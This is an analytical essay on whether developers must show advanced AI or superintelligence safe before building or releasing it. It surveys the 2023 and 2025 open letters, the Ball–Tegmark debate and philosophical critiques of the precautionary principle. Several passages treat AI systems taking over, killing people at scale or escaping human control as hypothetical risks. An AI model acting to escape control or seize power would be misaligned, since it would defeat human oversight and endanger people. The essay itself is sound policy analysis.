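# Must advanced AI be shown safe before release? The argument that the standard cannot be met, and the replies

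## The argument and the demands it answers

A central dispute in AI policy is whether developers should have to show that an advanced AI system is safe before they build or release it. Many countries already ask the makers of medicines, aircraft and nuclear reactors for evidence in advance. Some AI researchers and public figures want the same for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and above all for superintelligence, meaning AI that would greatly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Critics answer that no technology has ever met such a demand and none could, so imposing it would amount to a ban.

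Two open letters provoked much of the argument. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, published one of them in March 2023. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It based the pause on a principle with no end date, that laboratories should develop powerful systems "only once we are confident that their effects will be positive" and their risks manageable, with greater confidence required for systems with larger potential effects.

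During the pause, laboratories and outside experts were to write safety protocols that would make any system following them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". That phrase comes from criminal trials, where it marks the highest standard of proof. But the drafters' footnote to it cites as precedent a principle of the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries) that AI systems should not "pose unreasonable safety risk". That rule is much milder, because a risk can be reasonable given the benefits even when there is plenty of doubt about safety.

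The institute launched its second text on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). In a single thirty-word sentence, the signers call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will proceed "safely and controllably", and strong public support. A later count on the institute's website put the number of signers at 134,015.

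The signers differ on how much safety they want. In the institute's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio says he wants researchers to work out how to design systems "fundamentally incapable of harming people". His colleague Stuart Russell asks for much less, describing the sentence they both signed as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures.

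### The dispute over the 2025 statement

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, called the statement counterproductive and silly. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, a blog post by Zvi Mowshowitz, who signed the statement, reproduces much of the exchange that followed. Ball argued that turning the statement into policy would require a worldwide body with essentially unchecked power, and that nobody would enjoy signing that. The blogger Scott Alexander replied that people may declare a goal before they have a plan, because a declaration shows them how many others share it. He also asked why even Ball's version of the policy would be worse than doing nothing.

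Ball answered that he would have stayed silent if the signers had written that nobody should ever build superintelligence. The "until proven safe" clause troubled him because he could not see how research would proceed under it. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, who had imagined that the drafters included the clause as a compromise to make the statement more appealing to people like Ball.

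The phrase "until proven safe" is Ball's. The signers asked for consensus, and their sentence does not include the word "proven". Ball had some excuse for his reading, though, because a summary of the accompanying poll does give the condition as "until it is proven". A commenter copied that summary under plex's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), a forum post about the launch.

Ball objected more to a conditional ban on superintelligence than to an absolute one, because only the conditional ban requires someone to do the research that could one day lift it. He explained why in a debate with Max Tegmark, the MIT professor who heads the Future of Life Institute, transcribed in The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*, a podcast episode from late 2025. To learn whether a superintelligence is safe, Ball said, researchers must build one "to some extent" and study it in a constrained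 setting. Under a ban, only a specially licensed group could do so, and that group would hold a monopoly, perhaps as a "global governmental cartel of some kind". He also expected any legal definition of superintelligence to cover harmless systems, such as a future model that solves the open problems of mathematics and threatens nobody.

His other main argument was that nobody can prove a negative. The Federal Aviation Administration, the American aviation regulator, asks manufacturers for positive statements about many parts and procedures, rather than proof that a plane will never crash. For example, they might state that the turbine blades have a certain chemistry and meet a certain technical standard, or that the supplier has a designated risk officer. Tegmark accepted this description but drew the opposite conclusion. He too wanted companies to make measurable claims, such as the average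 number of flight hours before a failure, and to show independent experts that the harms are "small enough to be acceptable", as drug makers do with side effects.

Ball's aviation example works against him here. Regulators replaced one claim that nobody can establish (this plane will never crash) with many claims that engineers can check. The example is therefore a reason not to demand certainty, but it is no reason to stop demanding well-grounded confidence. Not all defenders of the statement insist on certainty. Mowshowitz writes that nobody can ever "prove" a superintelligence safe, and that people instead reduce the risk to an acceptable level, as they do with most other things, because not building it also has large downsides. He disagreed with an ally in the exchange, whom he names only as Simeon, who maintained that developers can prove safety before building.

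Ball's better objection was that a general-purpose model has no defined list of parts and purposes, unlike a plane, which has one job and whose engineers know roughly what failure looks like. It was therefore unclear to him what the positive statements would be about. He feared that a regulator with such a broad remit would end up voting on job losses, and that threatened industries would use the process to block competitors. Tegmark proposed starting with a single requirement, a good quantitative case before launch that the system will not overthrow the US government. This narrows the question but leaves open how anyone would calculate the answer.

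The two men also disagreed about learning from experience. Ball described what he considers the normal American sequence: companies build a technology, people use it, courts deal with the harms, and standards follow from what everyone has learned. He expected AI standards to develop this way over a decade or more. When Tegmark asked whether that might be after superintelligence, Ball answered "maybe, yes". Wiblin, who interviewed Ball for another podcast, reports that Ball finds some form of superintelligence very likely within twenty years and sees democratic government as "meant to be reactive".

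Tegmark granted that the reactive approach had worked for fire and for cars. He argued that it stops working once a technology is so powerful that even a single mistake is unacceptable, and he put hydrogen bombs and superintelligence in that category. Ball agreed in part, saying that civil liability handles extreme risks badly because the damages from something like a pandemic would exceed the assets of even the largest company.

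Tegmark's two replies are in tension. A clinical trial is a way of learning from mistakes, and it is tolerable because it exposes few people and the harm is limited to them. If one failure of a superintelligent system could be final, that failure might happen during the trial. A defender of the standard can still look for evidence from weaker systems, theory, or separately tested components, but then has to show that the results apply to the full system. Ball's question about where the evidence would come from is therefore hardest to answer for superintelligent systems, the case that worries Tegmark most.

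### The critics' case in five premises

Set out in order, the argument runs:

1. The standard demands confidence in a system's safety before anyone builds or releases it.
2. No technology has ever met that standard.
3. None could, because evidence of safety comes from use.
4. A condition that nobody can reach is a permanent ban.
5. The ban would cost more than the risk it prevents.

Premise 1 is about how the proposals are worded, and it holds for both letters, though they require confidence about different things. The 2023 signers wanted confidence that effects would be positive and risks manageable, which covers jobs and misinformation as well as catastrophe. The 2025 letter requires confidence about safety and control, and it separately requires public consent, which engineering could not secure.

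Premise 2 is a claim about history, so one clear counterexample would refute it. A reader of Mowshowitz's post put the premise most bluntly, asking whether any technology from fire to cellphones had ever met the two conditions of 2025. *AI Regulators Are More Likely To Run Amok Than Is AI*, an article in the libertarian magazine Reason attacking a Hawaii bill, makes a similar argument. It reads the precautionary principle as requiring inventors to prove that a product "will never ever cause anyone anywhere harm", and adds that it is hard to name a technology, from the wheel to quantum computing, that could not harm someone. That last point is surely right, but it shows only that any technology can cause harm. The histories of drugs, aircraft and reactors bear on the separate question of whether regulators have ever had good grounds for confidence before approving a technology.

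The argument depends mostly on premise 3. The article in Reason takes its theory from the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who in *Searching for Safety* (1988) attacked what he called trial without error. He argued that people who may do nothing until they know how it will turn out can do nothing at all, and that a society which makes new things hard to try also keeps its old hazards for longer. The same article quotes the deep-learning researcher Jeremy Howard, who supports premise 3 for a different reason. He argues that the maker of a general-purpose model cannot ensure that nobody will ever use it for harm, any more than the maker of a web browser can. More testing helps with Wildavsky's problem, which is what developers can know before release, but not with Howard's, which is what they can control afterwards. Judging premise 3 requires the statistics of testing and some account of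 how well laboratory results hold in the outside world.

A condition that nobody can *ever* meet is a permanent ban, so the doubtful part of premise 4 is whether this condition can never be met or just hasn't been met yet. Tegmark said he thought no company could yet make a safety case for superintelligence, and that he was content to wait twenty years if it took that long. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) offers a precedent from the 1970s, when biologists halted experiments with recombinant DNA, met at Asilomar in 1975 to agree on rules, and resumed. The record of other moratoria would be good evidence here, as would an advance description of the findings that would lift the prohibition, but the 2025 sentence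 contains no such description.

Premise 5 calls for estimates of probability, cost and benefit, and the debaters disagreed widely on these. In the debate on The Cognitive Revolution, Ball put the chance that AI systems take over and kill people on a vast scale at about 0.01 per cent. Tegmark put the chance of losing control of superintelligence at over 90 per cent if nothing like a drug regulator for AI exists. They were answering slightly different questions, and Ball later wrote that he had made his figure up on the spot because he considers the exercise unserious. Even so, the gap shows how much premise 5 alone can affect someone's view of regulation. Someone who shares Ball's estimate has reason to oppose a costly licensing regime even if companies could pass it, while someone who shares Tegmark's may welcome a ban, permanent or not.

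### Precaution and the burden of proof

Many critics, including Ball, describe their target as the precautionary principle. The term covers a family of rules that allow or require protective action against a serious possible harm before science has established the harm. The essay *Precautions & nature* says there are twenty or more definitions and places them on a continuum from weak to strong.

The standard weak version is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Governments agreed that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. The principle doesn't prohibit any activity, and it lets governments choose which cost-effective measures to take. A legislature could follow it by requiring AI companies to report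 accidents.

For the strong version, people usually cite a statement that 32 scientists, lawyers and activists adopted at a conference in Wisconsin. The Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN), one of the conveners, reproduces it in *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998). Under the statement, when an activity raises threats of harm, precautionary measures should follow even without full scientific proof of cause and effect, and "the proponent of an activity" should bear the burden of proof, not the public. The conveners added that those responsible for an activity "must vouch for its harmlessness". Read strictly, this forbids an activity until its proponent has shown it to be safe. Three years later the board of the Sierra Club, an American environmental group, adopted an even plainer text. *We support the precautionary principle* (2001) assigns the proponent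 the burden of proof "as to the harmlessness of the activity".

The burden of proof is the duty to produce the evidence, and whoever carries it loses when the evidence is inconclusive. If regulators must show harm, an uncertain product goes on sale, and the typical error is a false negative, in which they permit something harmful. If the developer must show safety, the uncertain product stays off the market, and the typical error is a false positive, in which something safe is restricted. Carrying the burden also gives a company a reason to investigate, whereas a company whose product is presumed safe may prefer not to look. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* takes this argument about incentives from the legal scholar Alessandra Arcuri.

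This leaves open how much the developer must prove. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry lists as a common misconception the idea that a proponent must prove safety with absolute certainty; the proof need only meet a certain threshold. Reason's "never ever" therefore describes an extreme form of the strong version, though the conveners' talk of harmlessness invites that reading. Cass Sunstein, another legal scholar, objects instead that the strong version is incoherent because restrictions carry risks too, according to a summary by Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas teaching site.

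Like Tegmark, Ball puts the burden of proof on the other side. He told Tegmark that new regulatory regimes should meet a high standard of evidence, and that the case for one in AI has not yet met it. But extinction from AI is hard to demonstrate concretely before it happens, so a strict version of Ball's rule would be hard to meet, as would a strict version of Tegmark's.

### Where the gate stands and how high it is

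A rule can gate the development of an AI system or its deployment. If it gates development, a laboratory needs permission, or must meet a condition, before it builds or trains the system. If it gates deployment, the laboratory may build and test freely but must show that the system is safe before putting it to use, whether for the public or inside the company (internal deployment).

Both letters concern development. According to the Future of Life Institute's FAQs, the 2023 pause covered only the training of models larger than GPT-4, not other research or systems already on the market. The 2025 prohibition likewise applies to building superintelligence. In the debate, however, Tegmark mostly defended requirements for release. He spoke repeatedly of what companies should show before they release a system, and his favourite comparisons were to drug makers and restaurants, which must satisfy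 an inspector before they sell. Ball remarked at the end that Tegmark had spent little time on the prohibition itself.

The change matters for premise 3. The objection that "we must build it to study it" has real force when the gate is at development, but not when it is at deployment, because by then the developer can collect evidence from the finished model. Campaigners choose the earlier gate anyway because a system that its makers cannot control might do its damage in the laboratory, before anyone applies for permission to release it. A rule that covers only public release would also not apply to a company that uses a dangerous model internally.

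The possible demands also vary in strictness, from requiring certainty that a system is safe to requiring only reasonable care.

| Standard | Example for AI | Force of premise 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty | A laboratory may release a model only after proving that it will never cause serious harm to anyone. | Decisive. No finite set of tests excludes every failure or every misuse. |
| Scientific consensus | A laboratory may train a superintelligent system only once most independent specialists agree that people can control it. | Strong. Specialists could agree on the basis of theory and weaker systems, but have no direct experience to go on. |
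| Numerical risk limit | A laboratory must show that the yearly chance of losing control of its model is below one in 10,000. | Varies with the number. The rarer the event, the less a test before release can reveal about it. |
| Reasonable assurance | A laboratory must give outside reviewers well-grounded evidence that releasing its model poses no unreasonable risk. | Moderate to weak. Tests and safeguards count as evidence, and remaining doubt is no bar. |
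| Reasonable care | After an accident, a court asks whether the laboratory took the precautions a careful developer would take. | None. The court judges conduct, which a developer can get right without knowing the outcome. |

The order is rough. Expert consensus does not by itself imply any particular level of risk, since experts might all agree that a system has a five per cent chance of disaster. The 2025 signers did not define "safely", so their condition could require agreement that a system is certainly safe or only agreement that its risks are acceptable. A strict enough numerical limit could be harder to meet than agreement that the risks are acceptable.

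Critics often switch to a stronger demand partway through the argument. Premise 1 is true of proposals that vary in strictness, but premise 3 is beyond dispute only when the demand is for certainty, and the conclusion follows only if both premises refer to the same demand. The argument is powerful against Bengio's "fundamentally incapable" standard. To succeed against Russell's "adequate safety measures", it would also have to show that no pre-release evidence could ever be adequate, which Ball did not claim. He would let companies release what they like short of gross negligence or recklessness, a looser standard than even the weakest of these demands. But he also told Tegmark that if credible people could specify a test and a passing score that would reassure them, he would gladly see it adopted, and he expected the laboratories to run it without a law.

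Defenders of caution cannot avoid the problem by accepting a weaker standard, because their own principle, stated by the 2023 signers, is that confidence must grow with the stakes. Reasonable care may be enough for a translation program, but a system that could end human control over events would have to meet a much stricter standard. The stricter the standard, the less of the necessary evidence anyone can gather before the system exists.

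## Whether the precautionary principle defeats itself

Some critics argue that a strict precautionary principle fails by its own standard, either because it leaves people less safe or because it forbids the measures it calls for. Much of this argument is about what the principle means, so people can assess it without first agreeing on how dangerous AI is.

### Learning safety from mistakes

*Trial Without Error* (Wildavsky, 1979), a letter to the journal American Scientist, explains why the accident at the Three Mile Island reactor in Pennsylvania did not change Wildavsky's mind. He had recently published an article claiming that taking no risks is the greatest risk of all. In the letter, he argued that the first models of any machine are unreliable, but that using them exposes faults, which engineers then correct to make later models safer. He wrote that the steam engine would never have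 survived a ban on every trial that might go wrong, because such a ban keeps faults hidden and leaves engineers with no early models to learn from.

In *Searching for Safety* he presented this as a choice between anticipation, which means predicting and preventing dangers, and resilience, which means recovering from harm and learning from it. *When Safety Becomes Dangerous*, Reason's review of the book, summarises why he usually preferred resilience. When many people make small ventures into the unknown, some come to harm, but society discovers hazards before committing itself to a response.

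Wildavsky also argued in the 1979 letter that guarding against every conceivable danger is so expensive that small organisations cannot compete, and a few large ones take over. He expected this to make serious accidents less likely. But an unforeseen accident would be more likely to end in catastrophe, because everyone would depend on the same few systems and would already have spent the resources needed for recovery.

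Ball's fear that a ban would hand superintelligence research to a licensed monopoly fits this argument well. But the argument also counts against releasing frontier models freely, because a model that millions of people use is not a small venture, and any fault in it is present everywhere the model is used. Wildavsky himself said he would want to limit nuclear power if it were about to dominate the energy industry.

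Wildavsky still saw a place for anticipation. He called the choice a matter of balance, and in energy policy he favored guarding in advance against the most likely or most dangerous evils. According to the publisher's summary of his 1988 book, he agreed that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm.

Tegmark's reply to Ball, that trial and error stops working once a single mistake is unacceptable, applies here too. Wildavsky recognized the problem with this. "If experience is unsafe, only theory is left", he wrote, and in theory the list of possible evils is endless. This fairly describes the debate about superintelligence, in which both sides argue mostly from theory.

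He argues against the strong version of the principle. The weak version is compatible with everything he says, and a law requiring companies to report accidents would speed up the learning he valued.

### Sunstein's paralysis argument

Wildavsky thought that strict precaution makes the world worse, while Sunstein objects that it gives no guidance. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein 2003) takes the strong version to require regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. To exclude absurd worries, Sunstein adds that the risk must meet a minimal threshold of scientific plausibility.

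Suppose somebody proposes an activity with a plausible risk. Nobody can show that the chance of harm is close to zero, so the proponent faces a burden of proof "that cannot be met" and the regulator has to step in. But regulation also has plausible risks. It can deprive people of benefits, as when a slow approval process keeps a good drug from patients. It can also replace one hazard with another. A country that bans nuclear power may burn more coal, and strict limits on arsenic in tap water may be so expensive that people turn to private wells with more arsenic. These risks easily meet the same minimal threshold of plausibility, so the precautionary principle forbids the regulation it required, along with leaving the activity alone and every measure in between.

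Sunstein therefore rejects the strong version because "it leads in no direction at all", not because it leads in a bad one. He repeated the argument in *Laws of Fear* (2005), and in the abstract of his article *Au-delà du principe de précaution* (2010), he called his claim conceptual. If he is right, better evidence about risks would not fix the principle, because the fault is in the rule itself.

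Suppose a model detects sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, earlier than doctors do. It would probably save 200 hospital patients a year, but there is a small chance that it has a hidden fault that would kill 50. The strong version forbids releasing the model because nobody can rule out the fault. It also forbids withholding the model, because 200 patients a year would probably die without it. To decide, a regulator has to consider how many people might die either way and how likely each outcome is, but the principle as Sunstein defines it includes neither factor.

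One reply is that the principle applies to activities and not to omissions. The Wingspread conveners wrote about "an activity" and its proponent, and a regulator who refuses approval is not proposing any activity. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a possible justification, that governments have a stronger duty to avoid harming people than to do them good. This makes the rule consistent, but only by giving less weight to the sepsis patients who die for lack of the model. Sunstein would suspect loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than a missed gain of the same size. He thinks it is one of the main reasons the principle seems to give guidance at all, since people see the harm a new product might do and overlook the harm it would have prevented.

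Alan Randall, who has written a book on risk and precaution, has a better reply. According to the same encyclopedia entry, he says the argument relies on the unstated assumptions that any risk triggers the principle and that the risks of acting and not acting are usually about equal. But most versions apply only to severe dangers, and in many historical cases, such as asbestos, the risks of regulating and not regulating were far from equal. If only one option risks a harm severe enough to trigger the principle, the principle gives a definite answer. Randall still accepts part of Sunstein's criticism, that a precaution should not leave people in more danger overall.

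The philosopher Daniel Steel makes that concession part of the rule. In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), he says that a precaution must be proportional, which requires consistency and efficiency. Consistency means that the version of the principle used to recommend a precaution must not also recommend against it. Efficiency means choosing the less costly of the precautions that pass this test. Before the principle applies, someone has to specify how bad a harm must be and how good the evidence for it must be, and the same thresholds then apply to the precaution's side effects.

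If the threshold is a plausible chance of any deaths, a ban on the sepsis model fails the consistency test, because the ban would probably cause deaths too. If the threshold is a plausible chance of human extinction, the principle no longer covers the sepsis model, and a prohibition on superintelligence might pass, but only if there were no equally plausible way for the prohibition to cause a disaster on that scale. The world body with unchecked power that Ball worries about might be such a way, if its power could become a permanent tyranny and the threshold covered harms of that kind. Under Steel's test, the two sides would have to argue about whether that outcome is plausible enough, which the test doesn't settle.

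There is also a good deal of room between prohibition and doing nothing. Sunstein borrows a list of four versions from the legal scholar Richard Stewart:

- Uncertainty about a risk of substantial harm should not prevent regulation.
- Regulators should add a margin of safety, keeping an activity below the level at which anyone has found or predicted harm.
- Those who carry on an activity that might cause substantial harm must use the best available technology, unless they can show that it poses no appreciable risk.
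- Regulators should prohibit such an activity unless its supporters can show the same thing.

The last two versions place the same burden of proof on the same people, but differ in what happens if the proof fails. One would require an AI company to adopt the best known safeguards, and the other would require it to stop. The paralysis argument is much stronger against stopping than against safeguards, because stopping gives up all the benefits of the activity, while safeguards may give up few.

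The OECD's *Understanding and Applying the Precautionary Principle in the Energy Transition* describes a hypothetical regulator who must decide whether to approve the first steam engine and already knows modern climate science. A ban would have prevented global warming, but also the escape from general scarcity. The chapter suggests that the regulator could have run small pilots or allowed the engine on condition of periodic reviews. This is sensible advice for a harm that builds up over generations, but it gives less protection against a sudden and permanent harm, because the review may come too late to correct anything.

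Sunstein does not apply the paralysis argument to the weak version of the principle, which he calls "unobjectionable and important". He suggests matching the response to the evidence, so that weak evidence of harm might justify more research, stronger evidence public disclosure, and still stronger evidence controls.

### Pascal's wager and Peterson's theorem

Neil Manson's *Formulating the Precautionary Principle* (2002) shows why dividing versions of the principle into weak and strong is too coarse. It identifies three parts in every version. The damage condition specifies the kind of harm, the knowledge condition specifies how much people must know about the link between the activity and that harm, and the remedy specifies what they should then do. For example, a rule might forbid a developer from releasing a model (remedy) if there is credible evidence (knowledge) that it could cause mass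 deaths (damage). Each part can be strict or lenient independently of the others, so a rule could impose a total ban, the harshest remedy, but only on very good evidence.

Manson's main criticism is of rules that require a remedy whenever a catastrophe is merely possible. He compared this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a small chance of infinite reward outweighs any finite loss. The usual reply is that there might be a different god who punishes exactly that belief. Manson argued similarly that the remedy might also lead to catastrophe. Drastic measures against global warming, for instance, could possibly cause an economic collapse that ends in nuclear war, so a rule that requires them because a catastrophe is possible would also forbid them.

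The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, an advocate of AI safety research, comes close to making Pascal's mistake. In *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), he answers people who think superintelligence is almost certainly impossible by multiplying the tiniest probability by "the infinite value of the Universe". But banning superintelligence also has some tiny probability of leading to extinction, for example because no one could then stop an asteroid or a pandemic. Multiplying that probability by the same infinite value supports the opposite conclusion equally well.

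Defenders can answer by requiring more than a bare possibility. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes David Resnik's proposal to take reasonable measures against threats that are serious and plausible. Scientific arguments must support a threat's plausibility, and they might appeal to explanatory power, precedent or coherence with existing knowledge. Resnik separates plausibility from probability, so a threat can qualify even when nobody can estimate how likely it is. This answers Manson's objection in principle. In the AI debate, the dispute then becomes whether the arguments for loss of control are better than the arguments for a disaster caused by the ban.

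Sunstein also accepts a stronger principle if it is limited to catastrophic harm, according to the same entry. He gave some of his reasons in 2003. A one in 100,000 chance of 100,000 deaths amounts to one expected death, but Sunstein wrote that it "deserves extremely serious attention". He also noted that most people would rather lose $20 for certain than take a one per cent chance of losing $1,980, although the gamble costs slightly less on average. People buy insurance for this reason, and he thought democratic governments would often do the same. So critics of AI regulation who cite his paralysis argument cannot assume he opposes all precaution against extreme risks. He would still ask what the insurance costs and which new risks it creates.

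The philosopher Martin Peterson has an objection that applies even to a principle confined to catastrophes. In *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (2006) he considered choices that may end in a fatal outcome, and a simple rule for making them: if one act is more likely than another to lead to a fatal outcome, and the fatal outcomes are equally bad, choose the other act. He then proved that nobody can follow this rule while also satisfying three conditions of rational choice:

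- **Dominance.** If one act turns out at least as well as another whatever happens, a rational person does not prefer the other.
- **Total order.** A rational person can rank the available acts, and the ranking never runs in a circle.
- **The Archimedean condition.** If the ordinary, non-fatal prospects get worse, some reduction in the chance of the fatal outcome would exactly make up for it.

Peterson's rule conflicts with the Archimedean condition. Suppose two acts have the same chance of a fatal outcome, but the second has slightly worse ordinary prospects. By the Archimedean condition, some reduction in the second act's chance of fatality would make the two acts equally good. But the second act would then be less likely to be fatal than the first, so Peterson's rule would make it strictly better, which is a contradiction.

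Defenders have most reason to drop the Archimedean condition. In *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (2017), Thomas Boyer-Kassem objects to it, among other premises, because some losses may be incommensurable with ordinary gains, meaning that there is no common scale for weighing one against the other. Someone who thinks that no amount of convenience could make up for a greater chance of human extinction has already rejected the condition. But keeping Peterson's rule in full would require people to give up every benefit of AI merely to reduce the chance of extinction from one in a billion to one in two billion. A defender can avoid this by ignoring differences in risk below some threshold, though that means abandoning the rule as Peterson wrote it.

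Randall objects to Peterson's assumption that people can list all the possible outcomes, rank them and judge their relative likelihood. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, these are ideal conditions for ordinary risk management, while the precautionary principle is for situations that lack them. The objection is fair for superintelligence but poor for an ordinary medical model, because a trial can estimate its failure rate.

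Both Peterson and Sunstein have also called the weak version empty because it doesn't tell anyone what to do. Steel replies that it limits how people may decide. Cost-benefit analysis, for example, needs numerical probabilities, so when nobody has them, a government may not insist on such an analysis before acting. Under this reading, a ministry that refused to consider any controls on AI until somebody calculated the probability of disaster would violate even the weak version. Not everybody already follows the weak version, either. Sunstein himself cites a poll in which nearly a fifth of Americans opposed any costly step on global warming until "we are sure" that it is a problem.

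### Whether advanced AI meets Gardiner's conditions

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried in 2006 to save a strong precautionary principle by limiting when it applies. He started with maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Maximin is too cautious for everyday use. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a choice between an option worth 7 or 6, depending on how things turn out, and one worth 15 or 5. Maximin requires choosing the first, which is worth 1 more in the bad case but 8 less in the good one.

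Gardiner therefore adopted criteria from the political philosopher John Rawls. Under these criteria, maximin is reasonable only when people cannot reliably judge the likelihoods and care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees. They must also find that minimum acceptable and the worst outcomes of the other options unacceptable, and they must be considering only realistic threats. Buying insurance often meets these conditions. Gardiner believed that much of the disagreement about precaution on climate change was really about whether the conditions hold, and the same is true of AI.

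Superintelligence probably meets the condition about likelihoods, given how far apart Ball's and Tegmark's estimates of disaster were. Nearly everyone would also find extinction unacceptable. People disagree more about whether the threat is realistic. Gardiner asks only for a credible threat, so a defender need not show that disaster is likely, but a critic who thinks the whole scenario is science fiction will deny that the threat is credible.

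The condition that little is lost by forgoing the gains is the hardest to meet. In the climate debate, the philosopher Catriona McKinnon compared two worst cases. In "Unnecessary Expenditure", precautions against a climate catastrophe turn out to be needless, and the world has wasted money that it could have spent better. In "Methane Nightmare", the world takes no precautions, the catastrophe comes, and survival on Earth may become very difficult or impossible. Needless precaution against AI could do much more harm than wasting money, because it could delay medical treatments that would have saved people. Yampolskiy, who is critical of rapid development, describes safe superintelligence as "a possible meta-solution to all the other existential threats". If he is right, people have strong reasons to care about the gains, and forgoing superintelligence does not guarantee an acceptable minimum,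 because the other threats would remain.

The economist Jonathan Aldred interprets the condition in a way that makes it easier to satisfy. According to the encyclopedia, he takes people to care little about the gains when the worst outcome is so bad that no gain could outweigh it. Many people would say this about extinction, which would also kill the patients the new treatments were meant to save. But Aldred's reading doesn't help if waiting also carries some risk of extinction, because the worst outcomes that maximin compares would then be equally terrible.

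A defender can also reduce what the cautious option gives up. A ban on superintelligence that leaves other AI alone would still allow the sepsis model, and if scientists later found a way to build superintelligence safely, the world would have lost only time. That loss is serious for someone who will die of a curable disease in the meantime, but a delay of ten or twenty years matters much less for humanity over several centuries. Gardiner's conditions therefore support a temporary, narrow ban much better than a broad or permanent one. But if critics are right that nobody could ever meet the terms for lifting the ban, it is permanent, and a defender would find it much harder to argue that little is lost.

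The philosopher Greg Bognar has argued that Gardiner's principle is redundant because, where its conditions hold, people would reach the same decisions by treating all outcomes as equally likely and choosing the option with the best average result. The standard reply is that assigning equal probabilities creates an illusion of knowledge. If superintelligence has two possible outcomes, safe and catastrophic, the method gives a 50 per cent chance of catastrophe. Dividing the safe outcome into "very beneficial" and "mildly beneficial" lowers that chance to a third, although nobody has learned anything about AI.

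### How critics brought the argument into AI policy

Policy writers often use the term "precautionary principle" more loosely than philosophers do. When the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, announced its 2019 report *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, by Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin, it defined the principle in its strong form.

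The report applies the label "precautionary principle" to three kinds of policy: those that treat AI as too dangerous to allow, too dangerous to allow unless proven safe, and too dangerous to allow without strict regulation. Only the second kind matches the definition. A government could adopt strict regulation because it had good evidence of harm, without relying on any precautionary principle.

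The ten objections are about the drawbacks of precaution, including slower and more expensive development, higher prices, less economic growth and a weaker position against China. These are reasons to think that the drawbacks outweigh the benefits, but none of them shows that the principle contradicts itself. A government could accept all ten and still follow the weak version, which recommends only cost-effective measures.

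The paper recommends an "innovation principle" instead, under which governments encourage innovation in general and build guardrails where necessary. It also proposes holding AI to the same standard of acceptable performance as humans. That proposal is fairly demanding, because someone would have to measure an AI system's performance to know whether it met the standard.

Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, defends "permissionless innovation", meaning that people may generally experiment with new technologies without asking permission. In *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), he defines the precautionary principle as a rule against an innovation until its creators prove that it "will not cause any theoretical harms". In support he quotes only the first sentence of the Wingspread statement, omitting the next, which deals with the burden of proof. Neither sentence mentions theoretical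 harms.

He takes most of his reasons from Wildavsky, whom he quotes, and adds that strict rules also miss problems nobody predicted. He would rather deal with harm afterwards, through lawsuits, consumer protection and agencies' power to recall products. This is a reasonable approach for many uses of AI. But it depends on being able to reverse a mistake, and regulators cannot recall a model, as they could a faulty car, once people all over the world have downloaded it.

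Thierer's argument also bears on the weak version. He says critics who hypothesise that an AI innovation carries a risk "need to prove it" with a cost-benefit analysis. Taken literally, this makes lack of proof a reason not to regulate, which the weak version rules out. But he may only mean that critics should provide evidence and consider trade-offs, and most defenders of the weak version would agree.

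He also makes a large exception, saying that extreme precautionary controls can be right when potential harms are "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic, or directly threatening to life". He believes that autonomous weapons already meet this test and calls the precautionary principle "the right default" for them. Because his list ends with "or", a catastrophic or irreversible harm might qualify even if it were neither probable nor immediate, which would make superintelligence a candidate for the principle he opposes. If he meant that the harm must also be highly probable, superintelligence would not qualify on present evidence. This ambiguity matters more to the dispute over superintelligence than his general preference for experimentation, which many supporters of the 2025 statement could share for ordinary AI.

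*The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024), published by the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, makes a narrower objection. It argues that risk-management methods derived from the principle suit older "big data" systems but not large language models, and it recommends separate rules for specific applications. Like Ball's point that a general-purpose model has no fixed list of uses, this is an objection to certain methods of assessing risk. It gives no reason to ignore uncertain risks, so it does not refute the weak version of the principle.

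On the other side, Yampolskiy says that "just like with any other product or service" the burden of proof is on developers. But he asks them to prove far more than other manufacturers must. They would have to show that their AI will be safe whatever its capability, however anyone customises it, whatever it learns, and wherever and for however long people use it. He admits that this is "a very high standard to meet" and compares it to showing that a particular pit bull is safe to everyone, which he says people have long known to be impractical. He thinks the most anyone can hope to show is "some non-zero probability of safe behavior".

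Together, these statements set exactly the standard that critics complain about. If developers cannot prove that a system is safe, requiring them to do so amounts to a ban. If a non-zero probability of safe behaviour is enough, the standard is almost worthless, since a system with a 99 per cent chance of causing disaster would meet it.

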